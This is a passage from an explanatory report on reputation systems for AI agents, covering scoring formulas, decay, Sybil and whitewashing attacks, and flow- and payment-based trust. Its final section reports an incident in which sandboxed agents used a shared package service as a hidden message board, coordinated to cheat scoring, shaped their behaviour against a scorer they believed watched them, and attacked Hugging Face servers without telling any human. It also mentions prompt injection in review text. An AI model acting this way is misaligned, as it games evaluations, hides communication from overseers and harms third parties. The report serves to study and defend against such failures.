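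A fixed cutoff may explain why the failure was so abrupt. If a share $f$ of an honest party's reviews are slander and the rest are perfect, its average review is $1-f$, which falls steadily from 0.6 at 40% slander to 0.45 at 55%. If the system treats everything below 0.5 as bad, all the honest parties cross that line at about the same time. An operator who only counts wrongly flagged parties would get little warning, but a general fall in scores across the registry would be visible earlier.

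An attacker with a single target can succeed with far fewer raters. To damage Tarn Valley's score, a competitor has to outweigh only the reviews of Tarn Valley, and old reviews count for less. After six days without new reviews, twenty perfect reviews count as much as five new ones, so five false zeros bring the score down to 0.5. The competitor may not need accomplices if it can create the accounts itself.

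Jøsang and Ismail's system could give less weight to reviews from raters with a weak reputation. Under their formula, a positive review from a rater with three good marks and no bad ones counts as half a review, and one from a rater with no marks counts as zero. Cairn's formula doesn't discount reviews this way. Adding a discount would weaken attacks from new accounts, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as ranking notes by their source does.

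Agents with good reputations can also be dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and making honest sales. One possible defence is to weight each review by the value of the transaction, so that a seller cannot build a reputation on trivial sales and use it for one large fraud.

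### Losing evidence by refusing everyone with a low score

The simulations also compared three ways of choosing a peer. Agents chose at random, chose in proportion to score, or refused any peer with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. Chard and colleagues measured how well the system identified liars with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged agents that really were liars and $R$ is the share of liars that the system flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. Random choice scored 1.00 and choice in proportion to score 0.94, but refusing low-rated peers scored only 0.07.

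The strict rule failed because nobody gave low-rated agents more work, so no new evidence about them arrived. With a shrinkage constant of 5, one zero review leaves a newcomer with a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17. The rule then excludes the newcomer before anyone can tell whether it is a liar. Gradually discounting old reviews does not help, because the newcomer's score rises towards 0.5 without reaching it, while its confidence falls towards zero.

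The F1 is low because the system could no longer tell a liar from an honest agent with one bad review. The low F1 doesn't mean that the liars did more harm, since an agent that gets no work can't give wrong answers. Slander also becomes easy, because shrinkage keeps a single review from moving the score far, but with a strict cut-off at 0.5, even a small move is enough to exclude a newcomer.

Choosing in proportion to score avoids most of this, because low-rated agents still get an occasional task. It caught 95% of the agents that turned bad after a good start, and caught the rest in longer runs. After the system flagged one of these agents, it got little work and its bad reviews faded. Other agents then started using it again, and it failed at least one more task before its score fell and the cycle repeated.

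Giving low-rated parties less work also biases the scores against them. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after someone who burns a hand on a stove, avoids all stoves, and never learns that most are cold. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a bad first impression reduces later trials without ending them. In one example, an option's true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it isn't. The learner's final average is $-0.141$ in expectation and is negative in 58.7% of cases, because one more trial corrects an unlucky start much less than ten correct a lucky one.

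The same bias occurs in human reviews. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* analyses more than 80 million online ratings and finds that items with high averages attract more new ratings. This lowers averages overall, most strongly for items with few ratings, which makes the rankings of those items less reliable. The ranking of a small supplier with an unlucky first month is less reliable for the same reason.

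An operator can reduce the bias by giving some work to parties chosen without regard to their score. The pump firm could occasionally order ordinary screws from a low-rated supplier, inspect them and pay after delivery, but it should not test a doubtful supplier with bolts that hold a pump together. An agent can test software tools in a sandbox with made-up data. The firm should also record which reviews came from random tests, because only those were not influenced by the supplier's earlier score.

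Random checks can also cover the reviews. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking system for AI agents that audits a random 1% to 5% of the reported dealings in each period. It also guarantees newcomers some visibility. Without that guarantee, a rule that demands confidence would shut them out before anyone could review them.

### Popularity and judged quality on Moltbook

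Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn's rating method on real agents. They selected the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments each from nearly all of them. Of these agents, 73% had an average rating above 0.65 and 10% had an average below 0.35.

The ratings were almost uncorrelated with popularity. Their correlation was 0.03 with upvotes and 0.02 with karma, the site's running measure of an agent's standing. Median karma was 117 for low-rated agents and 116 for high-rated ones.

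A language model did all the judging, and there was no independent record of which agents were trustworthy. A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the first model's. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, but both models may share the same mistakes. The models agreed least on middling comments, where a second opinion would be most useful.

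The test also provides little evidence about catching dishonest agents. Most low-rated comments were lazy or self-promoting, and they scored 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning. The judge found 18 attempts at prompt injection among almost 15,000 comments. An agent that writes thoughtful comments could still lie about a supplier.

Moltbook's votes may be an unusually poor signal. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million comments from the site and found that 97.3% had no upvotes. The agent with the most karma had written only four posts. They trace the lack of upvotes to the checklist that the site gives agents to run every half hour, which included reading and commenting but not voting. The agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts. Popularity may be a better signal on a site where people or agents vote with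 care.

For anyone building a registry, the practical lesson is that agents rate reliably only if rating is part of their routine. Cairn's add-on for Claude Code rates automatically. After a tool call, it sends the call and an excerpt of the result to a small language model, which writes the rating. The excerpt could contain text meant to manipulate that model, so Cairn instructs it to rate any such attempt 0, which helps only if the model recognises the attempt.

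### How fast to forget

A three-day half-life suits a web service that may break on Monday and work again on Thursday. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recommend a half-life of one to seven days for ranking agents. But the pump firm orders from some suppliers only every two months, or twenty half-lives, so evidence from the previous order would keep less than a millionth of its weight.

Fast forgetting also limits how good a score can get. Suppose a supplier receives one perfect review a week. With a half-life of $h$ days, the evidence just after each review approaches

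$$n = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-7/h}}.$$

The table shows the highest score this allows under Cairn's formula. It also shows what happens if the supplier turns bad after years of perfect reviews and then gets a zero every week.

| Half-life | Highest score | Zero reviews needed to bring it below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.56 | 1 |
| 7 days | 0.60 | 2 |
| 30 days | 0.77 | 5 |
| 180 days | 0.94 | 26 |

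With Cairn's half-life of three days, the supplier's confidence peaks at 0.29, so Cairn would never recommend it, despite years of perfect reviews. With a half-life of 180 days, the supplier could cheat its customers for half a year before its score fell below 0.5.

Forgetting helps with parties that behave consistently for a while and then change, but the best rate of forgetting depends on how often they change. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, studied parties that switch between good and bad phases without warning. If a party never changes, forgetting only throws away useful evidence. If it changes almost every time, its latest behaviour is little help in predicting its next, so the long-run average is again the best guide.

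The operator can look for that rate in the records if the store keeps every original rating, as Cairn does. The pump firm could recompute old scores with half-lives of 3, 30 and 180 days and see which scores best predicted the next delivery. Fasteners and software tools will probably need different settings.

Another option is to let confidence fade without changing the average. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a system that rates agents maintaining a shared knowledge base. It shrinks all of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same proportion, so an inactive agent keeps its average while the evidence behind it counts for less over time. For twenty perfect reviews, the average would stay at 0.955, whereas Cairn's falls to 0.917 after three days. This suits suppliers the firm rarely uses, provided an instance checks the confidence as well as the average, because a good supplier's average would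 still look excellent if it changed owners during a long period without reviews.

A copied score soon goes out of date, whatever the rate. In the simulations, agents that saved a score saw no change during a quiet period, then a sudden jump when the next rating arrived. An instance that copies a score into a shared note should add the time, and a later instance should look up the score again before relying on it.

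### Whether severe warnings should expire

Averaging can hide a rare but serious event. If a tool has twenty perfect reviews and one agent then reports that the tool tried to take control of it, the tool's score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. A malicious tool could exploit this by behaving well for most users and attacking a few. The registry should therefore display reports of serious harm separately from the score.

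Such a warning should probably not fade at the same rate as a complaint about slow service. Security teams face a similar choice when they share signs of cyberattacks. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving each kind of warning its own lifetime in MISP, a platform organisations use to share these signs. An internet address that an attacker used may soon belong to an innocent customer, while the digital fingerprint of a malicious file stays the same.

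In their formula, a warning starts with a score $B$ and reaches zero after a set time $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(t) = B\left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{1/\delta}\right).$$

The number $\delta$ controls the shape of the decline. With $B = 80$, $\tau = 7$ days and $\delta = 0.5$, the score is still 65 after three days but only 21 after six. A warning can thus stay strong while an attack is likely to continue, and the warning can then fade quickly. If somebody sees the threat again, the score returns to its starting value.

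The pump firm could give its warnings different lifetimes. Iklody and colleagues report that some accounting software already used MISP to warn accountants about transfers to bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. The account number in the forged Tarn Valley email belongs on a list of such accounts. It should stay there until a bank or the police confirm that the account is safe, whereas a warning about one late delivery can fade within months.

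If severe warnings never expired, a single false one could permanently damage an honest party. A reasonable rule is to let an unconfirmed warning apply for a short period, during which somebody has to investigate it. If the evidence supports the warning, it stays in force until a new check shows that the danger has passed. Otherwise it stops affecting decisions, though the report stays in the log. Repeating the accusation without new evidence should not restart the period.

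### Keeping the reasons beside the score

Very different histories can produce the same score. A party with twenty perfect reviews and ten zeros scores 0.64, and so does a party with thirty reviews of two-thirds each. The first may be excellent on most days and dangerous on others, while the second is always mediocre. An instance can only tell them apart by reading the individual reviews.

The timing of failures also affects how agents judge a teammate, but not in the way it affects a fading score. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), language models played a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. One teammate failed twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate's work when the failures came in consecutive games and 24% when the failures were far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference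 in the same direction. Cairn's formula could rate the widely spaced failures as worse, because one of them is more recent.

Neither response is always right. Two failures in a row may mean that a party has changed for the worse, or that two agents ran into the same brief fault. An instance can tell which from the written reasons. If ten reviews with a score of zero all report a lost connection on the same afternoon, the tool probably had one outage and may be safe to use again. If ten agents on different days report that a tool returned altered account numbers, an instance should not use it for payments, even if the tool's score is 0.64.

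Cairn lets raters record a written reason and the kind of failure with each score, and agents can retrieve these along with the rating history. Once a party has at least three reviews, Cairn also writes a summary of them. Every highlight in the summary must cite a review, and Cairn rejects citations of reviews that don't exist. This check can't show that a cited review supports the highlight, so an instance about to make a high-stakes decision should read the cited review.

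Showing the reasons is risky because a stranger's review can contain a prompt injection. The software can reduce this risk by first giving an instance just the score, the confidence and a fixed list of failure types. If a decision requires the full text, a separate model with no access to payments or the store can read it. Operators should keep the text even if their agents rarely read it, because without it nobody can find out why an honest supplier's score fell.

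## Making fake reviewers expensive

Cairn's scores were reliable only while most raters were honest. Where accounts are free, a single competitor of Tarn Valley can open enough of them to outnumber the honest raters.

### Why one actor can appear as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why a registry cannot easily stop one operator from posing as many reviewers. Computers on a network recognize each other only by identities, such as account names or cryptographic keys, and one operator can create as many of those as it likes. To find out whether two identities belong to different operators, a registry can rely on an authority that has checked, test the identities itself, or take the word of members it has already admitted.

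A test has to be something that an operator with one server could not do twice at once, such as a puzzle that keeps the server fully busy for a minute. If an honest reviewer can solve the puzzle with one cheap server, an attacker with 200 such servers can pass as 200 reviewers. If the registry tests accounts one after another, the attacker can reuse a single server for any number of accounts. Only testing all accounts at the same moment would prevent this reuse, which is hardly possible when reviewers join on different days.

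Vouching has a similar weakness. If the registry admits anyone three members vouch for, an attacker with three accounts can use them to admit thousands more.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having nearly equal resources. The authority may not be obvious, as when a system tells members apart by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that hand out those addresses. Certificates from an authority help only if each person can get just one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no way to ensure that.

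The message board Moltbook makes agents solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to control who can post, but the test achieves little. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), people can get past it by hand or with a language model and then post automatically. The study found two coordinated spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A registry that cannot rule out fake reviewers can still try to make each one cost more than it gains.

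### Starting again under a new name

Identities that are easy to create also help a party with a bad record, which can drop its old name and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing. Newcomers to Cairn start at 0.5, so any party with a lower score improves it by starting again.

This limits how much a bad record can deter anyone. Let $G$ be the future profit a seller expects with a good record, $B$ its profit with a bad record and $N$ its profit as a newcomer. Let $F$ be the fee for a new identity. A seller caught cheating will choose the better of its two options, keeping the bad record or starting again, so the most that its reputation can cost it is

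$$G - \max(B,\; N - F) \;\le\; (G - N) + F.$$

The right-hand side is the full cost of a fresh identity, which is the fee plus the business a newcomer misses. Making $B$ worse cannot raise the loss above this limit.

Suppose a well-reviewed supplier earns £1,000 a month through a registry. A newcomer earns £400 a month for its first six months and £1,000 after that, and registration costs £100. A fresh identity then costs

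$$6 \times (1{,}000 - 400) + 100 = £3{,}700.$$

A supplier that steals a £20,000 payment gains £16,300, even if the registry permanently marks its old name as fraudulent. The registry could remove that gain by raising the fee to £16,400, or by making newcomers wait about 33 months for full trade instead of six. Alternatively, buyers could keep any payment to one supplier below £3,700. Prosecution or a successful claim for the money would add to the deterrent, but neither depends on the registry.

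An honest newcomer also pays the £3,700. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, describe this as newcomers paying their dues, which in their model means accepting poor treatment from established players. They proved that no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than this in a large population whose members meet at random, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. If a registry treats newcomers better, cheats who return under new identities benefit too.

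A reviewer caught lying can likewise switch to a new account, so the penalty is at most what a new account costs. If accounts are free and new ones count as much as old ones, there is no penalty.

### A public registry with almost free reviews

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and reviewing them on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

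The registry bars only an agent's owner and operator from reviewing it. An owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet (a blockchain account) and reviewing from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent, and they pay only the network's transaction fee.

The researchers looked for reviewers who might be linked by checking which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They traced these payments back to their source and flagged reviewers with the same source, including those on different blockchains. Then they removed the flagged reviews and recalculated the scores.

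| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged reviews on the remaining scores, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

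On BSC and Base, most agents with a score had no reviews left to support it. The last row covers only agents that had both flagged and unflagged reviews (164 on Ethereum, 154 on BSC and 2,677 on Base). On Ethereum, flagged reviews had raised these agents' scores. The median increase was even larger, at 15.9 points, for those with a valid registration and a declared service, the agents a customer would be most likely to choose.

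Routine scoring could explain the negative figure for BSC, though it looks like slander. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews there, about three quarters of the total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Thousands of 70s will lower the average of any agent that other reviewers rated higher, even if nobody meant to harm it.

Attackers did not need many reviews, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Cairn avoids this by accepting only ratings from 0 to 1.

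Limiting the range does not stop an attacker who can afford more reviews. If $n$ reviews average $m$ and the highest allowed score is 100, the number of perfect reviews needed to reach a target $\tau$ is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil.$$

An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten perfect reviews to raise its average to 90, which costs 2.7 cents on Base. One perfect review was enough for the median agent on each blockchain to reach 90.

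### How reliable the flags are

Wallets with the same funder can belong to different people, because many people fund their first wallet from a cryptocurrency exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet. The paper describes no step that removes exchange wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be unrelated. Tracing the money back through several wallets could make this mistake larger, because the group would also include everyone whom the exchange's customers later fund.

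Reviews with a proof of payment raise another doubt. On Base, 770 reviews included one, and the method flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless as a sign of honesty, since the registry doesn't check them. But 669 reviews cited a payment code that led to a real transaction, nearly always through the escrow account of one agent marketplace. The reviewers may have been paying themselves, or they may be real customers whose wallets the same platform had funded.

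The method misses some fakes too. It excludes wallets whose first money came from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The researchers examined these separately and found one operator on Base that had funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive. An attacker could also evade the method by funding each wallet from a different source.

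The exact shares are therefore uncertain, and the figures are better evidence that the scores mean little than of how many reviewers were dishonest. Two other findings do not depend on the flags. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, and 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the type of payment that agents there normally use.

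### Scores that depend on who is asking

A registry normally shows every reader the same score for a given account. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no such system can be safe from Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that it calculates scores only from the links between accounts and treats no account as special. An attacker can create one fake account for every real one and link the fakes in the same way. One fake then has the same position as the best-rated honest account, so a symmetric system has to give it the same score.

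The fakes lose this advantage if the score starts from a particular reader, because they cannot copy the reader's own links. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths from the reader are safe. Maximum flow is one way to calculate such a score, and it treats trust like water in pipes. Every link has a capacity, and a party's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the reader.

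Suppose the pump firm trades with two companies, Holm Castings and Reeve Tools, which both also trade with Tarn Valley. An attacker owns a company, Brightbolt, and a thousand fake accounts, and has persuaded Holm to trust one of the accounts a little.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Pump firm → Holm | 60 |
| Pump firm → Reeve | 40 |
| Holm → Tarn Valley | 30 |
| Reeve → Tarn Valley | 25 |
| Holm → first fake account | 5 |
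| First fake account → each of the other 999 | 1,000 |
| Each fake account → Brightbolt | 1,000 |

Brightbolt has 1,000 recommendations and Tarn Valley has 2, but Tarn Valley scores higher by flow. It scores $30 + 25 = 55$, while Brightbolt scores 5 because everything that reaches it has to pass through the link from Holm. The maximum flow from the reader to a party equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate them. For Brightbolt, that is the capacity of the Holm link, which is 5. Adding a million more fake accounts or increasing the capacities between them would not change this score.

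To get a higher score, the attacker has to win trust from someone the pump firm trusts, directly or through others. If Reeve gave any of the fakes a trust of 8, Brightbolt's score would rise to 13. If the attacker took over Holm's agent, the score could rise to 60, which is all of the pump firm's trust in Holm. Flow therefore limits the damage from fake accounts but does little about a trusted party that turns hostile.

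It also gives an honest supplier that nobody in the pump firm's network has dealt with a score of zero, the same as a newly invented fake. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between generality, independence from trusted parties and resistance to Sybil attacks, and its method only limits what fake accounts can gain.

### Ranking sellers by real payments

If the capacities in the example are based on reviews, an attacker may gain capacity just by writing reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases them on payments instead. Its dataset contains 66 million payments that buyers made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. The payments covered 157 days and 16 blockchains and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

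Anduin recommends a service to a buyer by following three links. It starts from a service the buyer already pays, moves to that service's other customers, and ends at the other services those customers pay. A fake customer can join this network only by paying a service the real buyer uses. The attacker doesn't get that money back, whereas it keeps any money it moves between its own accounts, less the fees. The researchers prove that the score of an attacker's service cannot exceed the amount its fake customers have paid to the buyer's existing services, however many fake customers there are.

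The test compared three versions of the calculation on 813 buyers who went on to pay a service for the first time. A good ranking should put that service first among an average of 381 candidates. The table compares the best version with two simpler rules.

| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next service first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
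| Total use by anyone | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a service with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted about as well as counting similar customers, and manipulating it cost 23 times as much. Ranking services by total use made first place very expensive to fake because one service had millions of payments, but getting into the top 25 was cheap.

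Reaching first place for all 813 buyers cost $8,259, or 20% of their total spending. A place in the top five cost 4%, and first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. A fraudster might well find $291 worth paying.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already pays. An attacker could violate this assumption by first selling the buyer something cheap and useful. Once the buyer had paid for it, fake customers could pay the same service, and their money would return to the attacker. The paper does not include this attack in its costs.

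Payments are also an imperfect sign of quality, because a cheated customer has paid as much as a satisfied one. The test measured whether Anduin could predict what buyers would choose, not whether they chose well. The 813 buyers were also unusual, since only 3,656 of 136,646 buyers made any payment in the following month. All the researchers did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle has an interest in showing that payment records are useful, although the data came from public blockchains.

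### A cap on the money at risk

A flow score doesn't cap buyers' total losses to an attacker who sells under many names. Brightbolt scores only 5, but the attacker could use a thousand names, each scoring up to 5. If buyers risked £5 on each name, they could lose £5,000.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) closes this gap by letting payments use up trust. Before a payment goes through, the software must find and reserve enough free capacity on paths from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer is satisfied, the software frees the capacity and adds a direct link worth the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the capacity is lost permanently. A £5 payment to one of the attacker's names would thus fill the link from Holm, and none of the attacker's other names could receive anything until the buyer reports back. At any moment, the money at risk from all the fakes together is at most the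 total trust that honest parties extend to them.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed at this limit. Under two rules based on total reviews or total trade, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The researchers had designed those two rules so that each fake would add the same amount, so the test confirms that AgentValve works as designed but provides little evidence about real attacks.

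A new seller can buy its first trust from one of several accounts that everyone has to accept as honest. The fee is non-refundable and equal to the trust received, so a seller that pays £50 and then steals £50 has gained nothing. In the limit on deterrence, the fee $F$ rises with the amount a newcomer can steal. But each satisfied customer adds more trust, so a patient cheat can make honest sales first and steal a larger sum later.

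AgentValve also limits the harm from false complaints, which destroy trust between honest parties along the path of a payment. If paths can have at most six links, an attacker can destroy at most £5 of this trust for each £1 it has paid to honest sellers.

The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for complaints, the software frees the capacity and the seller can cheat again. The pump firm might not discover a misdirected payment for weeks, so it would need a long deadline, which would also tie up trust for honest sellers.

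For now, the cap would also block a lot of honest trade. The researchers built a trust network from real Ethereum payments, with 1,055 parties and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments between parties connected by some path. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them under any settings. At the most generous settings they report, 50 went through.

### What each barrier costs honest newcomers

Most registries will not have a record of everyone's payments, so they will have to choose among simpler barriers. Each makes fake reviewers harder to create but also places some burden on honest ones.

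| Barrier | Cost of a fake reviewer | Cost to an honest newcomer | What others learn about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Another person's or company's documents | Delay, or exclusion without accepted documents | Its legal name, at least for whoever checks |
| Deposit | Money tied up, and lost if the registry proves a lie | The same money, and the risk of losing it in a dispute | Little, unless the payment identifies the payer |
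| Proof of purchase | A real purchase, if the target is someone else's business | No right to warn others before buying | Who buys what from whom |
| Invitation | Deceiving or bribing a member | Exclusion without a contact | Who knows whom |

Of these measures, only verified identity directly limits how many accounts one person can have. It suits suppliers, who have to give their names to get paid anyway. It is harder on reviewers, since a small workshop may not dare to criticise its largest customer under its own name. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* adds that a real name can now be used to look up a huge, permanent store of information about a person. A fraudster may also be able to get around verification by registering several companies.

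The registry can protect privacy better by separating the identity check from the review. An authority confirms that an applicant is a real person and issues a single pseudonym for that registry, using cryptography that hides which pseudonym the person received. The slides *Cheap Pseudonyms*, which present Friedman and Resnick's work, list both this kind of commitment to one identifier and payment for identifiers. Readers don't know who a reviewer is, but a reviewer with a bad record cannot get a second name. The authority still has to be honest, and a person who loses the pseudonym or damages its record by mistake cannot start again.

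How well a deposit deters fake reviewers depends on how often the registry can prove they lied. If each account requires a £50 deposit, forty fake accounts tie up £2,000. If the registry proves that a quarter of them posted false reviews, the attacker loses £500 and gets the rest back. Honest reviewers also risk their deposits, because the first report of a fraud is often true but hard to prove. A firm that might lose £50 for a warning that mostly helps others may prefer to say nothing. The registry could reduce this problem by keeping deposits only when it proves a deliberate lie, such as forged evidence, and returning them when a claim simply can't be confirmed.

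Requiring proof of purchase works much better against slander than against self-praise. If Tarn Valley's smallest order is £25, a competitor has to pay Tarn Valley £1,000 to post forty bad reviews. But to post forty good reviews of its own company, the competitor can buy from itself and lose only fees and taxes. A registry should therefore check that the payment is real and came before the review, and give little weight to praise from customers who have never bought from anyone else. The requirement also keeps out warnings from people who detected a fraud before paying. The pump firm never paid the forged account, so it would have no purchase to show, and the registry would have to accept other evidence, such as the email.

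Invitations limit an attack only if members lose something by inviting fakes. Otherwise one dishonest member can admit any number of them, as Douceur showed for vouching. The registry can give each member a few invitations a year and treat all the accounts that descend from one invitation as a single group with limited influence. This is a simple form of flow-based trust, and it has the same main drawback, which is that a newcomer with no contacts cannot join.

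Which of these barriers are available depends on who runs the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The pump firm issues every key for its own store, so nobody can add an instance without its knowledge unless they steal a key or break into the system that issues keys. A group of firms that pool their warnings can require a signed contract from each member. The firm has to rely on deposits, purchases or flow only in an open registry, where it should treat a crowd of unfamiliar reviewers as weak evidence.

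### Many instances, one witness

Honest firms can also flood a registry. If the pump firm runs forty purchasing instances and each has its own account, one forged email that reaches a shared mailbox could produce forty reports. The instances also run on the same model, follow the same instructions and read the same store, so their reports are not independent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal (the person or organisation behind the accounts) rather than per address. For the pump firm, a registry could average the forty ratings and count the result as one review. That is too strict if the instances saw different things, because inspections of forty separate deliveries give more evidence about a supplier than an inspection of one. The registry can show both numbers, for example "one firm, forty deliveries", so that readers know how many parties reported and how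 much they observed.

If two firms' agents run on the same model, both agents may misread the same invoice format and report an honest supplier. A review should therefore name the agent's model as well as its owner, and a reader should look for at least one report from a person or from an agent that runs on a different model.

To apply any of this, the registry has to identify which accounts belong together. Honest firms can declare their accounts, and have a reason to if declared groups get more weight than unexplained clusters. Attackers will not declare theirs, so the registry still has to look for signs such as shared funding, identical wording or bursts of reviews within minutes. Those signs also flag innocent customers of the same exchange, so the registry should reduce a flagged group's weight only until someone has checked it, and should tell the reviewers how to show that they are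 separate.

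## Keeping the notes readable and useful to human overseers

Notes that come from known agents and cite real evidence can still work against the people responsible for those agents if the notes help later instances do something the overseers never wanted. Anyone who audits a store should therefore ask whose interests its notes serve. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why.

### A message board nobody had approved

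OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and did not intend them to communicate. But the sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, and the agents discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another.

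Investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

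Some of the exercises were probably impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds of them worked on this together. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents used the board much as the pump firm's instances use their store. The agent that started the board had little of its computing budget left when a newcomer arrived with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The older agent sent the newcomer a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer accepted the older agent's claim that one piece of code needed no further inspection, then became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

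The agents had found a way to work out the hidden codes without doing the exercises. They believed the scorer would read each agent's transcript and disqualify any agent that had seen its code too early, so they sometimes posted warnings on the board too, telling newcomers not to look at their codes. These warnings were specific and easy to act on, but they protected the newcomers' chance to cheat. They were also mistaken, because OpenAI's scoring included no such check.

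None of the agents warned a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some decided it was not their task or saw no way to reach anyone. Others treated the board as the authority. One agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked system, and gave up the idea when another agent objected. The objection did some good, but the agent that raised it was helping to lead the attack.

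### The records and the cost of reading them

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in the same service since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

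The messages that staff had overlooked later helped investigators understand the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, so they could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for each one's author. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more.

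The pump firm can test its own records the same way, by picking 100 notes and looking for the session that wrote each one. If a note has no matching session, either a log is missing or somebody has found another way to write to the store. Records held by someone else can also help check the firm's own. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe.

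The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts. They spent six days on site, over three visits, and used roughly $400,000 in API credits (payment for running AI models). Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

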